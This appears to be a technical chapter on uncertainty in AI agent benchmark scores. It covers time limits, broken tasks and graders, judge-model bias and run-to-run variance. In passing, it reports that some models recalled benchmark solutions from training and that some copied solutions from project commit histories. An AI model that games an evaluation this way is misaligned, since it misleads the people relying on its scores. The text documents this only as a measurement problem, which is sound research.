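| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 22.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 | 11.1 |
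| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 14.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 | 10.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 26.6 | 37.2 | 41.2 | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 2.6 |

The last column is a sensitivity coefficient, in points per doubling of time. For any two limits L₁ and L₂ with scores y(L₁) and y(L₂), it is

c = [y(L₂) − y(L₁)] / log₂(L₂/L₁)

The coefficient differs between models, so the time limit can change which one ranks first. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points with an eighth of the full time limit and trails it by 10.4 points with the full limit.

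The coefficient also depends on where the limit is set. For Claude Fable 5.2, the first doubling added only 2 points. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems kept improving as their budgets grew from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but the gain per doubling eventually declined. An evaluator should therefore measure the coefficient near the limit in use.

McFadyen and colleagues varied tokens instead of time, with up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. They measured the slope at the largest budget as

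g_cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

which is in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They called the remaining growth weak if g_cap was below 1, equivalent to about 0.3 points per doubling. All six models tested on Terminal-Bench were above this threshold at 10 million tokens.

The average gains from exceeding the usual published token budgets varied widely. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points, or about 3.5 points per doubling. On the software-repair benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, going from about 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. These gains apply to a protocol in which agents could submit repeatedly and, in half of the main experiment's trials, learned whether they were right. The FrontierMath figure is also based on only 12 problems.

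Readers often cannot tell where on such a curve a published score lies. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 papers, model reports and leaderboards covering these benchmarks and found that 47 gave no time limit and 42 gave no token limit.

A sweep of time limits can reuse finished trials, which avoids new model calls. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for evaluating agents on reasoning problems, re-scored recorded attempts under 17 lower time limits, counting correct answers that came after the limit as failures. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, agent system and benchmark, at least one lower limit kept at least 99% of the original accuracy. This method assumes that agents would have behaved the same way with less time.

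That assumption can fail badly. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours to design an aircraft. It scored 14.3 points higher with eight hours, even though 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours and none of the four-hour runs reached the limit. The model had paced itself to the time it was told it had. Re-scoring the eight-hour runs with a four-hour limit would have left those 38 results unchanged.

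Terminal-Bench 3.0 tells agents how long they have. An evaluation that sets the same time limit without telling agents may get a different score, so the measurand includes both the actual limit and what agents are told about it.

### What a timeout reveals about ability

If an agent is still working when a one-hour time limit expires, the evaluator knows that it needed more than an hour, but not how much more. Statisticians call this a censored observation. When a medical study ends with some patients still alive, researchers likewise know only a minimum survival time for those patients.

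Let T be the time an agent would need to solve a task, with T infinite if it never would. The pass rate under a limit L is

F(L) = P(T ≤ L)

An evaluation with limit L measures F(L). Censoring therefore creates no error if the measurand specifies that limit, but if the measurand is ability without limits, F(∞), then F(L) is only a lower bound.

Suppose 60 of the 190 failed trials in the invented evaluation ended at the one-hour time limit. The pass rate for one hour is still 60.0%. If the other 130 trials would still have failed without a limit, the pass rate without a limit lies between 60.0% (none of the 60 would have succeeded) and 72.6% (all of them would have, giving 345/475). Testing longer limits can narrow this range by showing how many of the 60 succeed with more time.

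AISI's *More compute, more capability* applies this reasoning to token budgets. If a model's score is still rising when the evaluation stops, AISI treats that score as a lower bound. The bound may be far too low for long tasks, which generally need the most tokens. One of AISI's exercises simulates an attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

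AISI also estimates the length of hacking task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the best models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

The comparison with medical studies is imperfect. Every patient eventually dies, but some agents would never solve the task, and a timeout does not show which ones. An agent can also solve the task and keep running until the limit, so some timed-out trials pass. In those trials T is below the limit, and grading the final state shows this.

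### A budget line for the one-hour limit

The hypothetical evaluation needs a correction, δ_limits, for any difference between the resources it specified and those the agents received. Suppose we know from the logs that every sandbox had its 4 GB of memory, and suppose all the reference solutions finish well within the hour. Then only the speeds of the machines and of the connection to the model are uncertain.

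To find the sensitivity coefficient, the evaluator repeats the evaluation with limits of 30 minutes and two hours. The pass rates are 58.0% and 62.0%, compared with 60.0% at the original limit, so the score rises by 2 points per doubling of the limit. This estimate is rough because, with 475 independent trials at each limit, chance alone gives the difference between two pass rates a standard uncertainty of about 3.2 points, or 1.6 points per doubling.

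Next, the evaluator uses timings of the same jobs on different days to estimate how far the effective time may have differed from the nominal hour. The evaluator judges that agents had the equivalent of 50 to 72 minutes, which is one hour divided or multiplied by 1.2. This range describes the average speed over the whole evaluation. The scatter of the results already includes variation in speed from trial to trial.

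On the doubling scale, the range is symmetrical around zero, with a half-width of log₂(1.2), or 0.263 doublings. For a rectangular distribution, the standard uncertainty is 0.263/√3, or 0.152 doublings. Multiplying by the sensitivity coefficient gives

u = 2 × 0.152 = 0.30 percentage points

The best estimate of δ_limits is zero, because the machines were as likely to be fast as slow. If the true coefficient were 4 points per doubling instead of 2, the uncertainty would be 0.61 points, less than half the 1.44 points for lost trials. If the coefficient were 11.1 points per doubling, as it is for Claude Fable 5.2 on OWE-Bench, the same variation in speed would contribute 1.7 points.

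Sweeping the time limit may not measure quite the right sensitivity, because it changes both the time the agent has and the time it is told it has, while a slow machine changes only the first. An evaluator who expects the model to pace itself could instead slow the sandbox and keep the stated limit at one hour. In the invented evaluation, the uncertainty budget's entry for limits is 0.30 points.

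## Faulty tasks and mistaken graders

The grade can be wrong even when every sandbox works and every agent gets its full hour. The grader can fail correct work (a false failure) or pass incorrect work (a false pass). In the invented evaluation, work is correct if it satisfies the instruction, so both errors count as harness failures.

### Correct work that fails and incorrect work that passes

Many coding benchmarks take their tasks from the history of open-source projects. The instruction is a description of a bug, and the tests are those the developers wrote for their own fix. These tests may check details that nobody could infer from the description.

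OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of tests that OpenAI calls too narrow. One task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, requires the agent to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the original developers chose but the task description doesn't mention. Even a solution that works fails with an import error if it has no function of that name.

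Tests can also be too wide, checking for behaviour the task description leaves out. One change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate bugs, but the task based on it describes only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

False passes often come from tests that check too little and accept incomplete repairs. They can also come from a broken environment. In the Terminal-Bench 2.0 task overfull-hbox, a faulty build left the grader without the correct data to compare against, so it passed outputs it should have failed.

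### The audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0

Before releasing Terminal-Bench 2.0, its developers had people and models review the tasks, and they tried to exploit the tests. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of defective tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* then audited all 89 tasks. One agent collected evidence on each task from its files, earlier transcripts and user reports. A second classified the defect and drafted a repair, and a third challenged the diagnosis and ran the reference solution. The maintainers decided what to change.

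Version 2.1 includes repairs to 28 tasks. In 16 tasks, the instruction and the grader did not match. Twelve relied on something outside the task, such as a software package or a web page, that had changed since release. Eight had problems in the environment, mainly tight resource limits. Some tasks had more than one kind of defect.

The table gives the pass rates on five of the repaired tasks, averaged over agents.

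| Task | What the maintainers changed | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Tests | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| sam-cell-seg | Instruction and tests | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| mteb-retrieve | Instruction and environment | 15.0% | 41.7% |
| query-optimize | Instruction and time limit | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| overfull-hbox | Reference solution | 53.3% | 36.7% |

No agent had passed sam-cell-seg before the repair, so the old results made it look like a very hard task. The query-optimize tests required the agent to leave a database file unchanged to the last byte, but the instruction did not state this requirement until the maintainers added it.

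Pass rates rose on 17 of the 28 tasks and fell on 10. If nothing changed on the other 61 tasks, the repairs raised the average pass rate on the whole benchmark by 4.2 points. Five tasks account for almost two thirds of the total change in either direction.

The ranking of the 19 agents hardly changed between the two versions. The rank correlation was 0.958, with a 95% interval of 0.881 to 0.979, and no agent moved more than three places, but individual scores changed by up to 12 points. When agents differ widely in ability, the correlation can be high even if the order of two close competitors depends on the version.

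How maintainers repair a mismatch between a task's instruction and its test affects what the task measures. In its earlier revision of the benchmark, Z.ai usually added the test's unstated requirement to the instruction. The maintainers of version 2.1 more often changed the test to accept any correct solution. *Benchmarks as Software* prefers the second approach because the first gives the agent part of the solution.

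The audit probably missed some defects. The agents flagged 35 tasks, of which the maintainers repaired 20, a precision of 57.1%. The maintainers also repaired eight tasks that the agents had not flagged, so recall was 71.4%. The final list of repairs drew partly on the agents' reports, so these figures may overstate the agents' accuracy. When the researchers tried the method on 34 tasks from other benchmarks, human reviewers confirmed 12 of its 14 flags but also found defects it had missed, including a wrong reference answer.

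Drift is easier to catch, because all 12 cases in the audit broke the reference solution. Rerunning the reference solutions before each evaluation would have found them.

### Why the hardest tasks are often broken

To assemble a set of difficult tasks, Shi and colleagues kept the 1,311 of their 6,627 tasks that three leading models passed in at most a third of trials. A judging model cut these to 307, which 14 human reviewers then examined. The reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates because they were broken rather than difficult. In one rejected task, from a benchmark on translating C programs into Rust, the grader accepted only one hand-written interface, so it failed correct programs that used a different one.

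The figure of one third applies to tasks selected for low pass rates, not to benchmarks as a whole. No model passes a task whose tests reject every correct solution, so selecting for low pass rates raises the share of broken tasks. Suppose that in a benchmark of 100 tasks, 5 are impossible to pass, 10 are sound but too hard for current models, and models pass the other 85. The broken tasks are 5% of the benchmark but a third of the 15 tasks that models fail.

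For the same reason, broken tasks account for a larger share of failures as models improve. If a model passes 60 of those 100 tasks, broken tasks cause 5 of its 40 failures, or 12.5%. If it passes 90, they cause 5 of its 10 failures, or half.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created in 2024 by having engineers select sound tasks from a larger set. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

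OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. Tests were too narrow in 35.5% and too wide in 18.8%, and 5.1% had other problems. The audit covered only hard tasks, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. At least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are therefore flawed. If none of the 82 could be passed without inside knowledge, a model that solved every sound task would score at most 83.6%.

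Some models had learned about the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description does not clearly specify, and the model recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. When OpenAI had GPT-5 probe three models from different companies, each reproduced original repairs or task descriptions that it must have seen in training.

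Each problem makes the other worse. A narrow test fails most correct solutions but passes a model that remembers the original solution, so the benchmark partly measures memory. The research group Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark, and runs only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own machines.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with 731 public tasks. It later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

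Auditors of SWE-bench Pro disagreed about how many of its tasks were broken. Investigating agents supervised by a researcher marked 27.4% as broken, and human engineers marked 34.1%. They differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers called the main problem in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit posted on the forum LessWrong, classified 15–24% of tasks as unsolvable, a narrower category than broken. An evaluator who relies on a single audit should therefore allow for uncertainty in the auditor's judgement as well as sampling error.

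### Correcting a score for grading errors

Once an evaluator knows that a grader lowers scores, the GUM's rule is to correct the score and then budget for the remaining uncertainty about the correction. The most direct correction is to repair the faulty test and rerun it on the saved final states. If the repair changes the instruction, the trials have to be run again, because agents might have acted differently with the new wording.

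Some graders can't be repaired one by one, either because there are too many or because they are models whose errors follow no obvious rule. The evaluator can instead correct the score statistically, as epidemiologists do when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Let p be the true share of correct solutions. The sensitivity Se is the probability that the grader passes a correct solution, and the specificity Sp is the probability that it fails an incorrect one. (Sensitivity in this sense has nothing to do with sensitivity coefficients.) The observed passes consist of correct solutions that the grader passed and incorrect ones that it should have failed, so the expected pass rate is

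y = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Suppose 600 of 1,000 solutions are correct, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98. The grader passes 570 of the 600 correct solutions and 8 of the 400 incorrect ones, for a score of 57.8% instead of 60%.

The same grader can raise a low score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of error cancel when p equals (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which is 28.6% for this grader. The grader understates the results of agents with a true success rate above 28.6% and overstates the results of those below it, so the differences between agents look smaller than they are. An agent that solved nothing would still score 2%, so a score of 2% on a very hard benchmark would be no evidence of ability.

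Solving for p gives

p = (y + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

The denominator, usually written J, describes the quality of the grader. It is 1 if the grader makes no errors and 0 if its verdicts have no connection with correctness. The sensitivity coefficients are the partial derivatives of p:

- for the observed pass rate, ∂p/∂y = 1/J
- for the sensitivity, ∂p/∂Se = −p/J
- for the specificity, ∂p/∂Sp = (1 − p)/J

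The coefficient for Se grows with p because only correct solutions can become false failures. Likewise, the coefficient for Sp is largest when most solutions are incorrect. All three coefficients have J in the denominator, so a poor grader magnifies every uncertainty. Multiplying each coefficient by the corresponding standard uncertainty and combining the products in quadrature gives the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use for their confidence intervals.

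### Estimating Se and Sp from an audited sample

To estimate the two rates, reviewers check a sample of solutions against the instruction and compare their verdicts with the grader's. They should reach their own verdicts before seeing the grader's. OpenAI had its engineers judge each SWE-bench Pro task independently before they looked at the automated analysis.

For the invented evaluation, suppose reviewers check work from the 500 trials and from pilot runs of the same model and scaffold until they have 120 correct and 200 incorrect solutions. The grader passed 114 of the 120, so Se is 0.95, with a standard uncertainty of √(0.95 × 0.05/120), about 0.02. It failed 196 of the 200, so Sp is 0.98, with a standard uncertainty of √(0.98 × 0.02/200), about 0.01.

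The way reviewers choose solutions to check affects the sensitivity estimate. The invented evaluation had three passes for every two failures, so a sample of 100 passes and 100 failures contains too many failures. About 99 of the passes and 8 of the failures would turn out to be correct, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 93% instead of 95%. To avoid this error, the evaluator can either draw solutions at random or weight the two groups by their true shares.

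The square-root formulas also assume independent errors. A faulty test is likely to reject similar solutions in all five attempts at a task, so five rejections may reflect a single fault. An evaluator can allow for this by resampling whole tasks instead of individual solutions. In the invented audit, the ten wrong verdicts came from ten different tasks, so the evaluator keeps the figures of 0.02 and 0.01.

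Published error rates can be hard to use because their denominators are unclear. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, audited the graders of SWE-bench Pro. ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026) reports that the audit found the graders accepted incorrect solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Read literally, these rates give an Sp of 0.915 and an Se of 0.76, and the overall error rate would have to lie between 8.5% and 24%. But VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that about a third of all the verdicts were wrong, which is impossible under that reading.

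The two rates add up to 32.5%, so they are probably shares of all trials. For an observed pass rate of 50%, that reading gives a corrected score of 65.5%, while the literal reading gives 61.5%. An audit could avoid the ambiguity by publishing its four counts (correct and incorrect solutions, each split into passed and failed).

### When a grader treats models differently

Checking solutions takes a lot of work. Estimating Se and Sp once and using them for every model reduces that work, but it is valid only if the grader is equally accurate for all of the models.

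In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the shortcut on exam questions with known answers. Two judging models graded the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy on biology questions was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows estimates of that lead based on the verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
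|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One Se and Sp for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate Se and Sp for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse, and its interval lies entirely on the wrong side of zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence, but dividing by Gemma's near-zero J made the interval too wide to be useful.

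PPI++ starts from the share of correct answers in the human-checked sample, then adjusts it for the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the answers and its pass rate on the sample. If the judge is poor, the adjustment gets little weight, so the method does not fail in the same way. Here, PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated the lead. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares several such methods and reports that uncorrected intervals never contained the true value when the judge's bias was substantial.

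Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, with intervals. A clear difference is a reason not to use the same correction across models, but the lack of one doesn't guarantee that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a confident lead when the two models were practically tied.

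Ordinary tests can also have different error rates for different models. The test that requires the name `get_annotation` fails most correct solutions, but a model that saw the original repair in training will tend to use that name, so Se is higher for that model than for one that worked out the solution.

The Terminal-Bench audit is consistent with such differences. If Se and Sp were the same for every agent, the corrected scores would fall on a straight line when plotted against the observed ones. Most of the scores on versions 2.0 and 2.1 do lie near a line, but Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code is more than 7 points above it, and the two weakest agents scored lower after the repairs. Some of this scatter is due to chance, and some arises because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs mainly helped agents that could solve hard tasks.

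### Judging models and the limits of more tasks

When the grader is a language model, it may score one system's style higher than another's. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured how much this matters with 350,000 judgments on chat benchmarks. In the main design, nine judging models scored the answers of 42 systems from 0 to 5, three times each. A system was a model with a particular prompt configuration.

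A judge that is strict with everyone does no harm to a comparison, because the strictness cancels. A judge that is strict with one system and lenient with another does. With n_i tasks, n_j judges and n_r repeats, the error variance of a system's score relative to the others is

σ²_si/n_i + σ²_sj/n_j + σ²_sij/(n_i n_j) + σ²_e/(n_i n_j n_r)

The first term reflects how well particular systems suit particular tasks. The second, the system-by-judge term, reflects how much particular judges favour particular systems. The third covers combinations of system, task and judge, and the last is the variation between repeated judgments. Adding tasks reduces every term except the second, which does not contain n_i. With a single judge, the second term stays at its full size however many tasks there are.

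On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the smallest difference one judge could reliably detect was 0.63 points with 30 tasks and 0.54 with 80. Based on the variances Anand reports, it would level off at about 0.47 with more tasks. All 17 MT-Bench improvements Anand collected from published papers were smaller than 0.54, with a median of 0.17.

Adding judges reduces the term, although judges from the same model family tend to share preferences. Anand expresses the limit as the highest reliability a single judge can reach, where 1 means that score differences reflect only real differences between systems. The limit also depends on which judges are used. For MT-Bench, it was 0.60 with all nine judges in the pool and 0.80 with only the six current ones.

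Asking a judge which of two answers is better raised the limit to 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators need to run each comparison in both orders. Comparisons also yield only a ranking or a win rate, not the verdict on each solution that a pass rate needs.

These figures come from chat answers, so the judge effect may be larger or smaller for agents' work, but the same algebra applies. If a judging model has a higher Se for one agent's solutions than for another's, adding tasks makes the result more precise but does not remove the bias.

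Repeating the judgments doesn't reveal this bias, and it can fail to reveal even ordinary noise. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were at first byte-for-byte identical to the originals, because the service that passed requests to the judges had stored the first replies and was returning them again. A Type A evaluation of those repeats would have put the judges' variability at zero. Anand discovered the fault because the logs contained an identifier for each reply, and the supposedly new replies had old identifiers.

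Judging models can also agree with one another without being accurate. On a set of news summaries that experts had also rated, moving from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the correlation with the experts' ranking only from 0.60 to 0.71. A panel of judging models therefore cannot replace the sample that people check.

### The grading correction in the invented evaluation

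After the correction for lost trials, the pass rate in the invented evaluation is 59.5%. With the audited values of Se and Sp, the corrected score is

p = (0.595 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.575/0.93 = 61.8%

so δ_grading is +2.3 points. The uncertainties of the two rates contribute as follows.

| Input | Value | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
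| Se | 0.95 | 0.02 | −0.665 | 1.33 |
| Sp | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.410 | 0.41 |

Different solutions supplied the two estimates, so the evaluator treats them as independent and combines the contributions to 1.39 points.

Most of this uncertainty comes from Se, so further checks should concentrate on correct solutions. Lee and colleagues suggest checking a small pilot sample, for example ten solutions of each kind, to find the best split between correct and incorrect solutions. Here, checking 229 correct and 91 incorrect solutions, the same total of 320, would have reduced the combined uncertainty to 1.13 points. The evaluator must not pick the extra correct solutions from those the grader passed, since that would inflate Se.

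If the audit had included only 20 correct solutions, Se alone would contribute 3.2 points of uncertainty, more than the correction itself, and the corrected score could easily be further from the truth than the original. Fiedler cites a 2003 result by Greiner showing the same problem in estimates of how common a disease is.

The correction also magnifies the uncertainty already in the 59.5%. Its sensitivity coefficient is 1/0.93, or 1.075, so the 1.44 points of uncertainty from lost trials become 1.55 points in the corrected score.

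## Variation between runs and between tasks

Repeated runs of the same agent on the same tasks usually give different scores. An evaluator can estimate this part of the uncertainty from the scatter of the results, which is a Type A evaluation.

### Ten runs of each configuration

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured variation between runs using 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings into 12 configurations, and ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks.

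The gap between a configuration's best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, the DeepSWE-preview model with the nano-agent scaffold scored between 28.8% and 32.4%. The standard deviation of a configuration's single-run scores was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, a score from one run has a standard uncertainty of 1.5 points from run-to-run variation alone, and averaging ten runs reduces it to 1.5/√10, or about 0.5 points.

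Small differences between agents therefore take many runs to detect. If single-run scores have a standard deviation σ and the agents truly differ by Δ, each agent needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/Δ²

runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With σ at 1.5 points, a 2-point difference takes nine runs per agent and a 1-point difference takes 36. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that reported gains of 2 to 3 points may be noise, since most papers run each agent once.

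Often a large part of a benchmark adds nothing to the variation between runs, because the agent always passes or always fails those tasks. For two configurations, Bjarnason and colleagues report the share of tasks the agent would solve at least once in five attempts and the share it would solve every time. The difference is the share with mixed results. Three other studies also show how many tasks had mixed results. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, used a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, to expose variation. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, tested a coding agent built on a small model, Gemma 4 E4B. *cua-speedrun* repeated its computer-use tasks with the model Astra.

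| Study | Agent | Repeats | Tasks with changing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 5 | 37% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 5 | 27% |
| *AgentLens* | GLM-5.1 | 5 | 16 of 32 |
| Nguyen | Gemma 4 E4B | 8 | 35 of 128 |
| *cua-speedrun* | Astra | 5 | 2 of 50 |

The table shows that a standard deviation taken from one agent or benchmark can be badly wrong for another. Astra averaged 90.8%, which leaves little room for variation, while Nguyen's agent failed 83 of the 128 tasks in all eight runs. The table can't be used to rank the agents by consistency, because the benchmarks and scoring rules differ.

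### Why temperature zero does not make runs identical

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The temperature setting controls how randomly the software chooses among them. At a temperature of zero, the software always chooses the most probable token, so repeated runs should be identical.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero never reduced the spread in scores between runs and sometimes increased it. At that setting, Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym scaffold still scored from 19.8% to 25.2%.

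*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which draws on work by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab, traces variation between runs to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how the results are rounded. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference in rounding can change which one the model outputs.

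A single different token can change whether an agent succeeds. In one example from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. With DeepSWE-preview and nano-agent, temperature zero only delayed the typical split from the 5th token to the 56th.

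### Separating model sampling from harness noise

The variation of 2.2 to 6.0 points has several causes. The model samples different tokens, the servers round differently, commands in the sandbox take different amounts of time, and some tests may be unreliable. Bjarnason and colleagues let all of these vary at once, so their data can't show how much each contributed. Subtracting the variance at temperature zero from the variance at the normal temperature wouldn't isolate the effect of sampling either, because the agent behaves differently at zero. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent scored 20.4% at temperature zero, compared with 31.4% at its normal temperature.

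To separate the causes, an evaluator can repeat one stage of a trial while keeping the earlier stages fixed.

| What the evaluator repeats | What stays the same | Variation measured |
|---|---|---|
| Grading of a saved final state | Actions and final state | Grader |
| Recorded actions in a fresh sandbox, then grading | Actions | Sandbox and grader |
| The whole trial | Settings | Model, its servers, sandbox and grader |

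*BTS-AgentBench* (2026), which builds tasks from logs of equipment data, supports the one of these repeats that needs the least computation. Its evaluator can be applied again to stored messages and tool calls without rerunning the model. If the score changes, the cause must be in the evaluation step.

Suppose a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and repeated trials of the same task have an average variance of 0.08. Replaying recorded actions gives a variance of 0.010, and regrading saved states gives 0.002. The grader then contributes 0.002, the sandbox 0.008, and the model and its servers the remaining 0.070. An evaluator who hosts the model can remove the servers' contribution by using software whose results do not depend on batch size. For a model accessed through a company's API, sampling and server effects usually cannot be separated.

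Each stage of an evaluation has to be repeated for its variance to be estimated separately. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, notes that without repeated observations at the lowest level, that level's variance ends up in the residual. An evaluation that grades each trial only once will therefore count the grader's noise as variation between trials.

Replays also need a sandbox that always starts in the same state. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recorded successful trials of a frontier model and replayed the actions without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, where each task has one fixed starting state, the replays succeeded on 71.1% of tasks, about as many as the model (70.6%). On their own benchmark, which varies the data, appearance and starting screen, the replays succeeded on 6.9%, compared with 45.7% for the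 model, so a failed replay there can't be used to judge the sandbox's reliability.

A less demanding approach is to remove the visible harness failures before calculating any variance. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and excludes runs with signs such as exhausted credit, a dead sandbox or no tool calls. Harness faults that leave no such signs still contribute to the variance. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) instead counts timeouts and unrecoverable errors as wrong answers, so its estimates of an agent's inconsistency include harness noise.

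The Type A entry already covers scatter from any cause, but separating the causes still matters because harness faults often affect many trials together and mostly turn passes into failures, which lowers the average as well as adding scatter.

### Variance within and between tasks

Let pᵢ be the agent's true pass rate on task i. The within-task variance σ_w² is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is zero if the agent always passes or always fails each task. The between-task variance σ_b² is the variance of the pᵢ themselves. If p is the overall pass rate, the two add up to the variance of a single trial on a randomly chosen task:

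p(1 − p) = σ_b² + σ_w²

In an example from Milletarì and Kundu's *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), an agent solves hard tasks 20% of the time and easy tasks 80% of the time, and three quarters of the tasks are hard. The overall pass rate is 35%. The within-task variance is 0.16 for both kinds, and the between-task variance is 0.0675. Their sum is 0.2275, which equals 0.35 × 0.65.

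In the invented evaluation, the observed pass rate of 60% gives a total variance of 0.24. Suppose we estimate from the five attempts per task that 0.16 of this is variance between tasks and 0.08 is variance between attempts at the same task. Mustahsan and colleagues measured similar values when they ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of 165 GAIA questions. The between-question variance was 0.160 to 0.187, depending on the difficulty level, and made up 63 to 77% of the total. In *EVA-Bench*, by contrast, the variance between trials exceeded the variance between scenarios on all nine metrics.

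When each task has few attempts, the between-task variance looks too large because chance also spreads out the observed task pass rates. With m attempts per task, those rates have variance σ_b² + σ_w²/m. In the invented evaluation, this is 0.16 + 0.08/5 = 0.176, so the evaluator has to subtract 0.016 to get the between-task variance.

Mustahsan and colleagues used a formula without this subtraction. For GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA questions, their estimate of the between-question share fell from 65% with two trials per question to 56% with 64. Omitting the subtraction would by itself raise a 56% share to about 64% with two trials, so it explains nearly all of the change.

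### A fixed set of tasks or tasks of this kind

With n tasks and m attempts at each, the variance of the mean score is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm)

if the tasks are a random sample from a larger population. The first term is the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. It belongs in the budget if the claim is about tasks of this kind, and not if the claim is only about this fixed set. The tasks in a fixed set may differ enormously in difficulty, but a repeat of the evaluation would use the same ones.

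In February 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced its publication AI 800-3 in *New Report*, which calls the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. AI 800-3 analyzes 22 models' answers on three question-answering benchmarks. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so whether one model was better depended on which accuracy the evaluator meant.

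A common shortcut treats all trials as independent and estimates the uncertainty as √(p(1 − p)/N), where N is the number of trials. For the invented evaluation, this gives √(0.24/475), or 2.2 points. That estimate is too high for the fixed set of tasks, where only within-task variance counts and the uncertainty is 1.30 points. It is far too low for tasks of this kind in general, because the choice of 100 tasks alone contributes √(0.16/100), or 4.0 points.

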